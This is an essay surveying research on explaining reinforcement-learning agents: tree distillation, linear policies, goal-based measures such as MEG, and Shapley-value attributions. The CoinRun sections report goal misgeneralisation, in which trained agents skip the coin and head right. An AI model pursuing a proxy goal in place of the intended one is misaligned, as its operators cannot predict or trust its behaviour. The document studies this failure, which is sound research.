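Trees tend to grow as large as their training allows. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves and then tried to shrink them. Before any pruning, the average rewards were:

| Task | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 488 | 500 |
| MountainCar | −102 | −101 |
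| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 233 | 149 |
| LunarLander, continuous controls | 236 | 262 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 |

In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where simulated robots have to run and walk, the trees lost around half of the reward, which Ringer and Tokic attribute to the cap on leaves. In LunarLander, the tree did much better than the network. They suggest this was because the network had adapted too closely to its training and the simpler tree generalised better.

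They compared three ways of pruning the tree. One limits its depth, and another stops splitting a group of states once nearly all of them have the same action. The third, which worked best on most tasks, counts how often the agent uses each node, removes the least-used ones and runs the agent again. If the reward has dropped too far, it puts nodes back, because some rarely used nodes are essential.

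The method cut a CartPole tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance. In LunarLander with continuous controls, it cut the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the average reward fell from 236 to 206, still above the 200 that counts as solving the task. The 32-leaf tree's score may be partly luck, because the trees with 31 and 33 leaves scored 168 and 194, a tree with 126 leaves scored 164, and scores varied widely between landings.

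Ringer and Tokic accept or reject each cut to the tree by its effect on reward, and never check whether the smaller tree still agrees with the network. Reward is the right test for a replacement. But a pruned tree is a new policy, so we can infer little from its size about how long an explanation of the original network would have to be.

### Policies that were simple all along

A tree can also be long because trees suit the task badly. Each node compares one feature with a threshold, so if the right action depends on a weighted sum of features, the tree has to approximate a slanted boundary between actions with many small steps. Parity, with its million leaves, is a more extreme mismatch. In MountainCar, Ringer and Tokic's trees grew to as many as 340 leaves, while the linear policy above has nine numbers.

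Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, showed that linear policies, with no neural network, can do well on much harder control tasks. Training starts with all weights at zero and tries many small random changes to them, both adding and subtracting each one. It then moves the weights towards the changes that earned more reward.

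HalfCheetah has 17 features and six motors. A linear policy computes each motor's output as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which takes 108 numbers in all. Over three training runs, such policies reached an average reward of 5,024. Ringer and Tokic's tree of 1,024 leaves scored 5,023 on a later version of the task, and VIPER's tree, with 9,757 nodes, scored 4,014. In Hopper, the linear policies also beat every neural method that Mania and colleagues compared after the same amount of practice. In Walker2d, one neural method scored about 3,500 after a million steps, against 894 for the linear policies, but the linear policies beat four other neural methods after five million. For a simulated humanoid, Mania and colleagues found linear policies with rewards above 11,500, the highest reported at the time.

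So a task handled by a network with thousands of weights may need only a hundred. In HalfCheetah, however, the best neural method in the comparison reached a reward of about 11,500, more than twice the linear policy's, and nobody has shown that a policy of 108 numbers could do as well.

The linear policies also show that a policy can be short and exact without explaining the behavior it produces. When Mania and colleagues repeated the humanoid training many times, some of the policies made the humanoid hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirling motion. Anyone with the weights can calculate the force on every joint in every state. They would still have trouble telling from the weights that the humanoid hops, because its movement over many steps also depends on the physics.

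### Describing a policy without replacing it

The graphs of Topin and Veloso are meant to show what an agent will do over many steps. The method begins with recorded states and sorts them by the action that the policy takes. Within each group, it calculates how strongly each yes-or-no feature $f$ affects the reward the agent can expect:

$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\, p_1}.$$

$q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average expected rewards of the states without and with the feature, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of such states in the group. For example, suppose half of the states in a group have the feature, and the average expected reward is −2 with it and −6 without it. The importance is −4 × 0.5, or −2. Topin and Veloso would split this group, because they keep splitting groups until no feature's importance is above 1 in absolute value. Each final group becomes a node of the graph, and the recorded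 moves determine the probability of going from one node to another.

The test used a made-up production task in which the agent makes an item out of other items that it has to make first. Each additional kind of item doubles the number of states, which ranged from 32 to about a billion. The graphs grew more slowly than the number of items. They predicted the agent's later actions correctly when nothing in the task depended on chance, but when making an item used up its ingredients only some of the time, the predictions got steadily worse the further ahead they went.

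This is encouraging, but the task has a tidy structure and the policies came from an exact planning method, so the policy of a trained network may not fall into so few groups. The graphs also depend on which states the agent recorded. In a version with about 33,000 states, a graph built from a tenth of them was right 93% of the time about which features matter, compared with 98.7% for a graph built from four fifths.

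A contrastive explanation, like some of the trees in the maze study, states only how a policy $\pi$ differs from a policy $\pi_c$ that the reader already knows:

$$e(S, \pi_c) = \begin{cases} \pi(S) & \text{if } \pi(S) \neq \pi_c(S),\\ \text{“same as } \pi_c\text{”} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A contrastive explanation determines every action only when combined with the known policy used for comparison, so its full length includes the length of both. It still leaves the reader less to learn if they already learned the known policy for some other reason. If the known policy is itself an unexplained network, the explanation can specify exactly what changed after further training and still leave most of the agent's behaviour unexplained.

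Narayanan and colleagues found no significant benefit from contrastive trees, even when these were about half the size of the complete ones. They suspect this is because remembering the known policy takes effort. But they kept every tree to ten leaves or fewer, so the study doesn't show whether a contrastive tree helps when a policy of a thousand leaves differs from a familiar one in only three places, which is where it should help most.

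People who were given the complete trees predicted the correct action between 83% and 90% of the time, depending on the condition. So even when a tree is short and practically exact, people who read it will sometimes predict the wrong action.

### Trees about networks that stay in use

A tree that replaces a network has to perform well, but it doesn't have to agree with the network. Agreement is needed when the tree describes a network that still chooses the actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) mainly tests performance, by checking whether the tree can maintain balance for 1,000 steps. *ReShap* (2026) reports agreement, measured as how often simple stand-ins choose the policy's action.

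A tree's high reward can be evidence that it doesn't accurately describe the network. Two policies that take the same action in every state earn the same reward on average. Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander tree scored 233 and its network scored 149, so the two must act differently in some states that affect the reward.

Bastani and colleagues' tree for toy Pong had a perfect score in 50 test games, but a verifier found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The network did not make this mistake. The researchers corrected the tree by adding one node at the top, and the verifier then proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses. This is an excellent result for anyone who wants to use the tree, but the proof doesn't apply to the network, and Bastani and colleagues say they can't tell whether the network has faults of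 its own.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, try to address this gap for groups of five to seven simulated drones that send each other messages. Their trees agree with the networks in 97.9% of test states. Using a model based on the trees, a verifier calculated that the drones collide in 0.3% of runs, below the 1% limit. Farooq and Iqbal then simulated the original networks, and the results for the safety properties were within 0.6 percentage points of the verified ones.

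That is reassuring about the drones, but the evidence about the networks comes from simulations, which are random tests. The trees can't supply a proof, because they agree with the networks only 97.9% of the time. If disagreements occurred independently, a tree would match its network throughout only about 1.4% of runs that last the maximum 200 steps. The trees aren't short either, with roughly 1,800 to 4,200 leaves for each drone. They also depend on 50 hand-designed features, because trees built on the drones' raw observations agreed with the networks only 78.2% of the time.

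A tree can also mislead readers about what a network responds to. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated power grid by switching connections at its substations, then distilled it into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test runs, compared with 37 for the network. One reason may be that the network chose its actions partly at random, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state.

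The tree chose the network's preferred action in only 78.3% of test states. Dmitruka and Freivalds also scrambled the values of one feature at a time to see which features each policy depends on. The network depended mostly on how heavily loaded the power lines were, and the tree on how the substations were connected. Such tests can mislead when features are correlated, as they are in a power grid. But if the result is right, an operator who consulted the tree to learn why the network switched a connection would look at the substations, when the network was mainly reacting to the load on the lines.

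## The case for explaining an agent by its goal

An operator of the simulated power grid could ignore the inner workings of both the network and the tree and say that the agent switches connections to prevent overloads. Such explanations, which can be very short, state a goal and leave the reader to work out which actions would achieve it.

Suppose an agent moves up, down, left or right on an open grid of 100 by 100 squares. Recording one of four moves takes two bits, so a table of its moves in every square takes 20,000 bits. If the agent always heads for the same square, 14 bits are enough to identify that square. The reader also needs to know that the agent moves sideways to the target's column and then up or down, but this rule is short and the same for every target.

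The advantage grows if the target changes from run to run. A table then needs a line for every combination of position and target, 200 million bits in total, while "it walks to the marked square" covers every combination.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell claimed in 2000 that a reward function defines a task more briefly and robustly than a policy does, and carries over better to new situations (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is about recovering a reward function from an agent's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends a related idea, the intentional stance. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), he holds that we may ascribe mental states such as goals to a system to the extent that this helps us predict its behaviour.

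Ng and Russell's claim is about tasks, though, and agents can do the same task in different ways. Mania and colleagues trained simulated humanoids that all had the same reward function, yet some hopped on one leg and others walked backwards. On the open grid, the 198 other squares in the target's row and column have a single best move. In the 9,801 squares outside that row and column, two moves are equally good. If the agent chooses between them by a simple rule, stating the rule takes a few more bits. If its choices follow no pattern, a complete explanation needs another 9,801 bits, which makes it about half as long as the table.

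Agents also make mistakes. A beginner and a grandmaster both play chess to win, but nobody could predict the beginner's moves from that goal alone. Likewise, the goal "push every box onto a target" isn't enough to predict which hard levels the Sokoban agent will fail. To predict an agent's actions, the reader also has to know how it pursues its goal and how well.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

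MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's criterion into a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG compares how well we can predict an agent's actions if we assume it pursues a certain goal with how well we can predict them if we assume it acts at random. The goal is a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a value.

Because an agent can pursue a goal badly, MEG allows for every level of competence. For each level, it uses the policy that achieves that much utility on average and is otherwise as random as possible. In the usual reinforcement-learning setting, these policies have the form

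$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_\beta(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_\beta(s,a'))},$$

where $Q_\beta(s,a)$ is roughly the utility the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then carries on in the same imperfect way. At $\beta = 0$ the agent moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it takes the best action more and more reliably. MEG uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the real policy $\pi$ best:

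$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big],$$

with $|A|$ for the number of available actions.

For example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. Let the utility be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best fit is $\beta = \log 2$, which predicts that the mouse runs towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

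MEG can also be read as the number of bits that knowing the goal saves when recording an agent's choices. In bits, the two scores are 0.28 and 1. Recording each of the first mouse's choices takes one bit without the goal and about 0.72 bits with it. On the 100 by 100 grid, knowing the target rules out at least two of the four moves, which saves at least one bit per step. Naming the target takes 14 bits, which the savings make up within 14 steps.

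MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where the agent must get from one top corner to the other without stepping onto the cliff between them. The best policy scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal and 18.9 when four did. The task is easier with four goal squares, so more policies do well by accident and success is weaker evidence of a goal.

A policy that made a random move a tenth of the time had a MEG score of only 2.4 for the task's own reward. When the researchers used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the same policy, the score was 26.1. One likely reason for the gap is that MEG assumes imperfect agents rarely make serious mistakes, while this policy made serious and minor ones equally often. A low score can therefore mean that MEG models the agent's errors incorrectly, even if the goal is right.

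A high score doesn't guarantee a short explanation either, because MEG doesn't penalize long descriptions of the goal. The network that represented the utility function had 256 hidden units, and therefore at least hundreds of weights, while a table with one move for each of the 40 squares takes only 80 bits. If the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since its goal could be to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over states, and mention a penalty for complex utility functions as an alternative.

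Comparing a goal with a table of reactions as explanations of behavior can distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that is lost. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison for walks on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. It calculates how probable each walk is if the walker has some goal square, averaged over all the squares, and if the walker follows a table that picks a move from the type of square ahead. The negative logarithm of each probability measures how long a description of the walk has to be. For walks that went straight to a fixed square, even though the intended goal was elsewhere, it was 14.1 with goals and 30 with tables. For walks that mostly wandered at random, it was 72 with goals and 69 with tables. However, the researchers generated the walks with hand-written rules, and a table that reacts only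 to the square ahead is a weak alternative to a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. A good fit may be enough to predict what the mouse does now, but the three goals no longer all lead to the same prediction if someone replaces the cheese with bread.

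### One policy, many goals

MEG works only because it assumes a particular kind of imperfect agent. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without such an assumption, in the case of a machine trying to learn people's preferences by watching them.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits behaviour into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits the policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function fits every policy with a suitable planner, since a planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any goal.

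Take the agent that walks to a square $G$ on the open grid. All of these pairs give the right move in all 10,000 squares:

- a competent planner, with a reward for reaching $G$;
- a planner that always outputs this policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whichever move the policy makes and 0 for the others;
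- a planner that collects as little reward as it can, with a penalty for reaching $G$.

Choosing the simplest pair that fits doesn't settle which goal the agent has. Given the shortest program for any pair that fits, applying its planner to its reward gives the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into a planner that always outputs it. The pair with no goal is therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest pair, and so is the greedy pair. On the grid, the planner with no goal can contain the path-finding rule with $G$ written into it instead of the 20,000-bit table. The pair in which the agent hates $G$ and plans as badly as possible needs two extra minus signs.

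In a contrived programming language, this constant can be so large that the right pair is by far the shortest. In an ordinary language, a difference of a few bits is no reason to believe either that an agent hates the place it always goes to or that it doesn't.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that for people, the right pair is longer than the pairs without a sensible goal, and they support this with examples. The right pair would have to specify, for instance, exactly how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for wine, and why the effect is larger for chocolate. People also disagree across cultures, and with their own earlier judgements, about which choices are irrational, so a description of someone's behaviour doesn't contain all of this information.

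The ambiguity does little harm to a complete explanation of a fixed policy, because all four pairs lead to the same action in every state and the reader can use whichever is easiest. But it matters if the agent changes. If a developer improves the grid agent's planning, an agent whose goal is to reach $G$ will still go there, but one that planned badly and whose goal is to avoid $G$ will start to stay away. Mistakes about the reward function can also do serious harm when a machine acts on a person's behalf. Whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

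Armstrong and Mindermann reject several repairs. Penalizing computing time doesn't help, because a planner that always outputs the policy takes no longer to run than the policy. Restricting only the length of the reward function still allows the pair with zero reward, and restricting only the length of the planner still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to have similar lengths would still permit the zero-reward trick in half the states and the greedy trick in the other half.

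They are more hopeful about looking at how an agent reaches its decisions. In their example, Alice has a very strong hand at poker, but Bob's confidence suggests that his is even better. She calls, perhaps because she wants to win money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and trusts her reading of his face. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, she wants the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half, she wants him to win. This inference works only if the quantities in the algorithm stand for what their names suggest. The quantities in a neural network have no names, so researchers have to find out what they stand for, as they did for the path channels in the Sokoban network.

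The other solution is to assume something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observing behaviour cannot justify them, and they think people rely on shared ones when judging each other's motives. MEG assumes that an agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but it also allows negative values of $\beta$, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random.

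The developer of a trained agent also knows the reward function used in training, a kind of evidence nobody has for people. The reward function suggests what the agent's goal might be, but the two may differ.

### The coin at the end of the level

Cobbe and colleagues introduced the video game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents perform on levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level, must get past obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right.

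Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained for. In every training level, getting the coin and going right had required the same moves.

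*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested an agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A program that kept moving or jumping to the right, without looking at the screen, got it in 55.5%. The researchers think the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it. The researchers also report that an agent trained with their company's algorithm got the coin in 71.7% of levels, after a person had chosen between two candidate goals. Outsiders can't easily check this result because the algorithm is proprietary.

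"Go right" was only one of the goals that fitted the training levels. Each level ended at a wall, so the agent could also have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases.

They also looked at the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was there. Someone who inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. So looking inside a network can also suggest the wrong goal if the part examined doesn't choose the actions.

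### When a goal predicts new actions

Agents trained on slightly more varied levels did much better. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also went for coins placed elsewhere. Varying the coin's position creates training levels where the two goals require different moves and only one earns the reward.

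It isn't always this easy. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. Even when they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on its location until the region was quite large.

A goal is good evidence of what an agent will do in new situations if the agent has already faced situations, in training or in a test, where rival goals would lead to different actions. Otherwise the goal only summarises what the agent has done. If the marked square on the 100 by 100 grid has always been in column 60, row 40, "it walks to the mark" and "it walks to column 60, row 40" are equally good summaries. Moving the mark once would show which is wrong.

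Showing that an agent seeks a mark would not fully identify its goal, since it might be responding to the mark's colour or to its shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, though its training gave no reason to expect one choice over the other.

Predictions based on an agent's goal get worse as the task gets harder, even when the goal is right. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, to walk to a goal square on grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. Fewer of the model's moves were on a shortest path when the grid was larger or had more walls. Mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference, which suggests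 that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

Some of the agent's errors had a pattern that the goal doesn't explain. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Predicting this agent's mistakes therefore requires knowing about the key as well as the goal.

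An agent may also go to the wrong place because it is mistaken about where the right place is. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between an agent's picture of the world and the actual world limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour. They therefore trained probes to decode the model's map of the grid. The map gave only the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some of its wrong turns may have been sensible given the map's errors.

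## The case for explaining single decisions, and the effect of dependent inputs

Reading the weights, fitting a tree and naming a goal are all attempts to explain everything an agent does. A power grid operator may need only a local explanation, such as why the agent switched a connection last night.

The most common explanation of a single decision is an attribution, which gives each state feature one number for its share in the agent's action, so it is always short. Many attribution methods only require running the network on chosen inputs, so nobody has to reverse-engineer the network or find a simpler policy to replace it. It is harder to decide what a feature's share is. The share should depend on what the agent would have done without the feature, but if features depend on each other, there is more than one way to remove a feature.

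### Sharing out the credit

The Shapley value comes from the theory of games in which players achieve something together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two do. If the parties join a vote in random order, the second one to join always turns a failed vote into a successful one. Each party comes second a third of the time, so each gets a third of the credit, even though C has only 2 seats.

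In general, let $F$ be the set of players and $v(C)$ what a group $C$ achieves on its own. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big).$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to the group $C$, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before $i$. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other formula satisfies these four axioms:

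- efficiency: the shares add up to $v(F) - v(\varnothing)$;
- symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share;
- nullity: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing;
- linearity: if two games are combined into a weighted sum, each player's share is the same weighted sum of their shares in the two games.

Nullity doesn't follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Dividing the result equally among all players satisfies those three and still rewards players who add nothing. The dispute over dependent features centres on nullity.

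To explain a policy, researchers treat the features as players, and $v(C)$ is the probability that the agent takes a certain action when it knows only the features in $C$. The policy determines this probability only when $C$ contains every feature. Suppose two cars at a junction see a road sign with a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles), and both turn right. The first car follows the direction if that is visible and otherwise chooses at random. The second turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance, and chooses at random if it sees neither. The two behave identically when they see the whole sign, but the first car's attributions are 0.5 for the direction and 0 for the distance, while the second car's are 0.25 for each.

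A trained network usually has no defined output when some of its inputs are missing, so someone has to choose how to define it. Beechey and colleagues consider retraining the agent on fewer features, but the new agent would be solving a different problem. A special "unknown" value doesn't help, since the network wasn't trained with it. The usual approach is to fill in the missing features with values from other states and average the policy's outputs.

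### Two ways to fill in a hidden feature

Let $f(s)$ be the probability of the action in state $s$, $s_C$ the values of the known features, and $S$ a random state, with $S_{\bar C}$ for its values of the hidden features. Marginal filling-in draws the hidden features without regard to the known ones:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(s_C, S_{\bar C})\big].$$

Conditional filling-in uses only states in which the known features have their present values:

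$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big].$$

Researchers also call marginal filling-in "off-manifold" or "interventional" and conditional filling-in "on-manifold" or "observational". These names are easy to confuse. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026), which uses Shapley values to guide an agent's training, reverses the names of the two methods between its introduction and its equations.

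The two methods give the same result if the features are independent. Suppose instead that two binary features, each equal to 1 half the time, agree with probability 0.9. The policy copies the first feature and ignores the second. The agent is in state (1, 1) and takes action 1.

Both methods give action 1 a probability of 0.5 if the agent observes neither feature, and 1 if it observes the first feature or both. They differ only if the agent observes only the second feature. Marginal filling-in then sets the first feature to 1 in 50% of cases, so the probability is 0.5. Conditional filling-in sets it to 1 in 90% of cases, because the second feature is 1, so the probability is 0.9.

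With two features, the Shapley value is the average of what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\big].$$

Marginal filling-in gives the first feature 0.5 and the second 0. Conditional filling-in gives the first feature half of 0.5 plus half of 0.1, or 0.3, and the second half of 0.4, or 0.2. The second feature therefore gets two fifths of the credit, although the policy never uses it. In the rarer state (1, 0), conditional filling-in gives the first feature 0.7 and the second −0.2, because the second feature is now evidence against the action.

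Now let the features always agree, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) ever occur, and compare "copy the first" with a policy that takes action 1 only if both features are 1. The two policies act alike in both of these states. They differ only in (1, 0), which the agent can't reach. In state (1, 1) the attributions are:

| Policy | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
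| 1 only if both are 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Conditional filling-in gives the same attributions to two policies that act alike in every reachable state, because it averages only over states that occur. Its attributions describe how the agent's actions relate to the information in each feature. Marginal filling-in also runs the policy on combinations of feature values that never occur, so its attributions describe the function the network computes.

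However, marginal attributions don't describe that function fully. Consider a third policy that takes action 1 if either feature is 1. With marginal filling-in, its attributions are 0.25 and 0.25 in state (1, 1) and −0.25 and −0.25 in state (0, 0), the same as for "1 only if both are 1". Yet the two policies act differently in both unreachable states. Marginal attributions depend on a policy's actions in unreachable states, but a reader can't always infer those actions from them.

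### The argument for ignoring the dependence

The popular software package SHAP is based on work by Lundberg and Lee (2017), who proposed conditional filling-in and used marginal filling-in as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal filling-in is the right method, and that trying to improve on it by estimating conditional values is a mistake.

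Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the difference between observing something and bringing it about. A falling barometer is a reason to expect rain, but pushing its needle down by hand is not. They say an attribution should likewise measure what happens if someone sets one of the program's inputs and leaves the others alone. How the features are related in the outside world doesn't matter, because only the inputs cause the program's output.

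Janzing and colleagues use the policy that copies the first of two features that always agree. Conditional filling-in gives the second feature 0.25 in state (1, 1), even though changing it would never change the output. Shapley values still satisfy nullity, but only for the game $v$, and under conditional filling-in the second feature adds to $v$ because it reveals the first. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) offers a weaker axiom, under which a feature must get zero if neither the model nor the data distribution depends on it.

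Sundararajan and Najmi had already pointed out the problem with unused features. They also conclude in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) that conditional attributions are highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose an agent's speed, position and fuel level are exact measurements, and no value occurs twice in the records. Any single feature then identifies the whole recorded state, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit. Shapley values average over all orders, so the three features get equal shares, whatever the policy does. In practice, researchers need to pool similar states, and the attributions depend on how they do it.

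Sundararajan and Najmi also object to both methods on other grounds. Suppose the output is the sum of two independent features, each 1 or 2, and the first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 50%. When both are 2, the first feature gets 0.1 and the second gets 0.5, although both contribute equally to the sum. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, because the second feature is further from its average and so does more to explain why the output is unusual. On this view, an attribution explains how a decision differs from the average one, so it depends on how common each input value is, even when the features are independent.

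### The argument for respecting it

Frye and colleagues argue the opposite in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). The paper reports experiments on several shortcomings of marginal filling-in and introduces two ways to estimate conditional values. Marginal filling-in can combine the speed of a parked car with the position of a car in the middle of a motorway. Such inputs do not occur in training, so the network's outputs for them may be arbitrary, and marginal attributions average over these outputs.

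If the features always agree, nothing in training favours one of the two policies in the table over the other, so an agent could learn either by chance. Two equally good agents could then have different marginal attributions because of a state that neither will ever enter.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for rankings of features. It assumes the Rashomon property, which roughly means that equally good models can rank features differently. Suppose one agent copies the first feature and another copies the second. A ranking can't match what each agent uses, stay the same for both agents, and always put one feature above the other all at once. Conditional filling-in avoids the contradiction by giving the two features equal credit.

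Conditional filling-in also has a practical drawback. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls it the standard choice for Shapley value explanations, but notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown and must be approximated. An error in that approximation changes the attributions even if the policy is known exactly.

I think the better method depends on how the explanation will be used. If a sensor could fail, the operator needs to know which inputs the network uses. Suppose the second sensor gets stuck at 0. The policy that copies the first feature behaves as before, but the one that requires both features never takes action 1. Only the marginal attributions differ between the two policies. If the sensors are reliable and the operator wants to know which readings go with the action in normal use, the difference between the policies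 doesn't matter, and it is right that conditional attributions don't reflect it.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third method, which accounts for how one feature affects another in the world. In the example where the features always agree, suppose the second feature causes the first. Setting the second then also sets the first, so in state (1, 1) the policy that copies the first feature gets attributions of 0.25 and 0.25. If the first causes the second instead, the attributions are 0.5 and 0. The method therefore distinguishes cases that the other two treat alike, but it requires knowing which features cause which.

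### The agent's own part in the dependence

In most uses of machine learning, the data exist before the model, but an agent produces its own data because its actions help determine which states it meets next. Attributions for one state can therefore change when the agent's behaviour changes in other states.

Suppose a delivery robot returns to its base exactly when its battery is low, and it also observes whether it is dark. Each is true half the time. If the robot's working hours leave its battery low every night and never during the day, the two features always agree. When the battery is low and it is dark, conditional filling-in then gives each feature an attribution of 0.25. If the robot changes its working hours so that its battery level is independent of the time of day, the attributions become 0.5 for the battery and 0 for the darkness, even though its rule for returning to base has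 not changed.

Marginal attributions would be 0.5 and 0 in both cases, but they also depend on how the agent usually behaves. If the robot charges so often that its battery is low only a tenth of the time, the battery's attribution for a decision to return rises to 0.9, because returning is now rarer.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, account for dependence between features in a framework called SVERL. They fill in hidden features from the states the agent meets under its own policy. Earlier researchers had often applied the SHAP package directly to an agent, and so treated the features as independent.

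### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

SVERL also distinguishes between attributions that explain behaviour (the choice of an action), outcomes (what follows from that action, such as the total reward), and predictions (estimates of those outcomes).

Suppose a road sign shows the direction and distance to a destination, and a car turns right because the sign points right. The direction contributes to the car's behaviour, but it contributes nothing to the outcome if turning left leads to the destination by an equally short route. The distance doesn't affect the car's behaviour if the car ignores it, but it helps anyone who wants to predict how long the trip will take.

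Some earlier researchers computed Shapley values for the value function, which predicts the total reward from each state. Beechey and colleagues use a small grid to show how this can mislead. The grid has two rows of two squares, with the goal beyond the upper row. Each move subtracts 1 from the total reward and reaching the goal adds 10, so the agent collects 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper. The best move from every square is north, and the agent always makes it. It spends equal time in all four squares.

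For an agent in a lower square, the predicted reward is 8.5 if neither coordinate is known. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces this to 8, whether or not the column is known. The row coordinate therefore gets an attribution of −0.5 because it helps to predict the reward. But the agent would go north and collect 8 even if it knew nothing about its position, so hiding the row from it would not change the reward.

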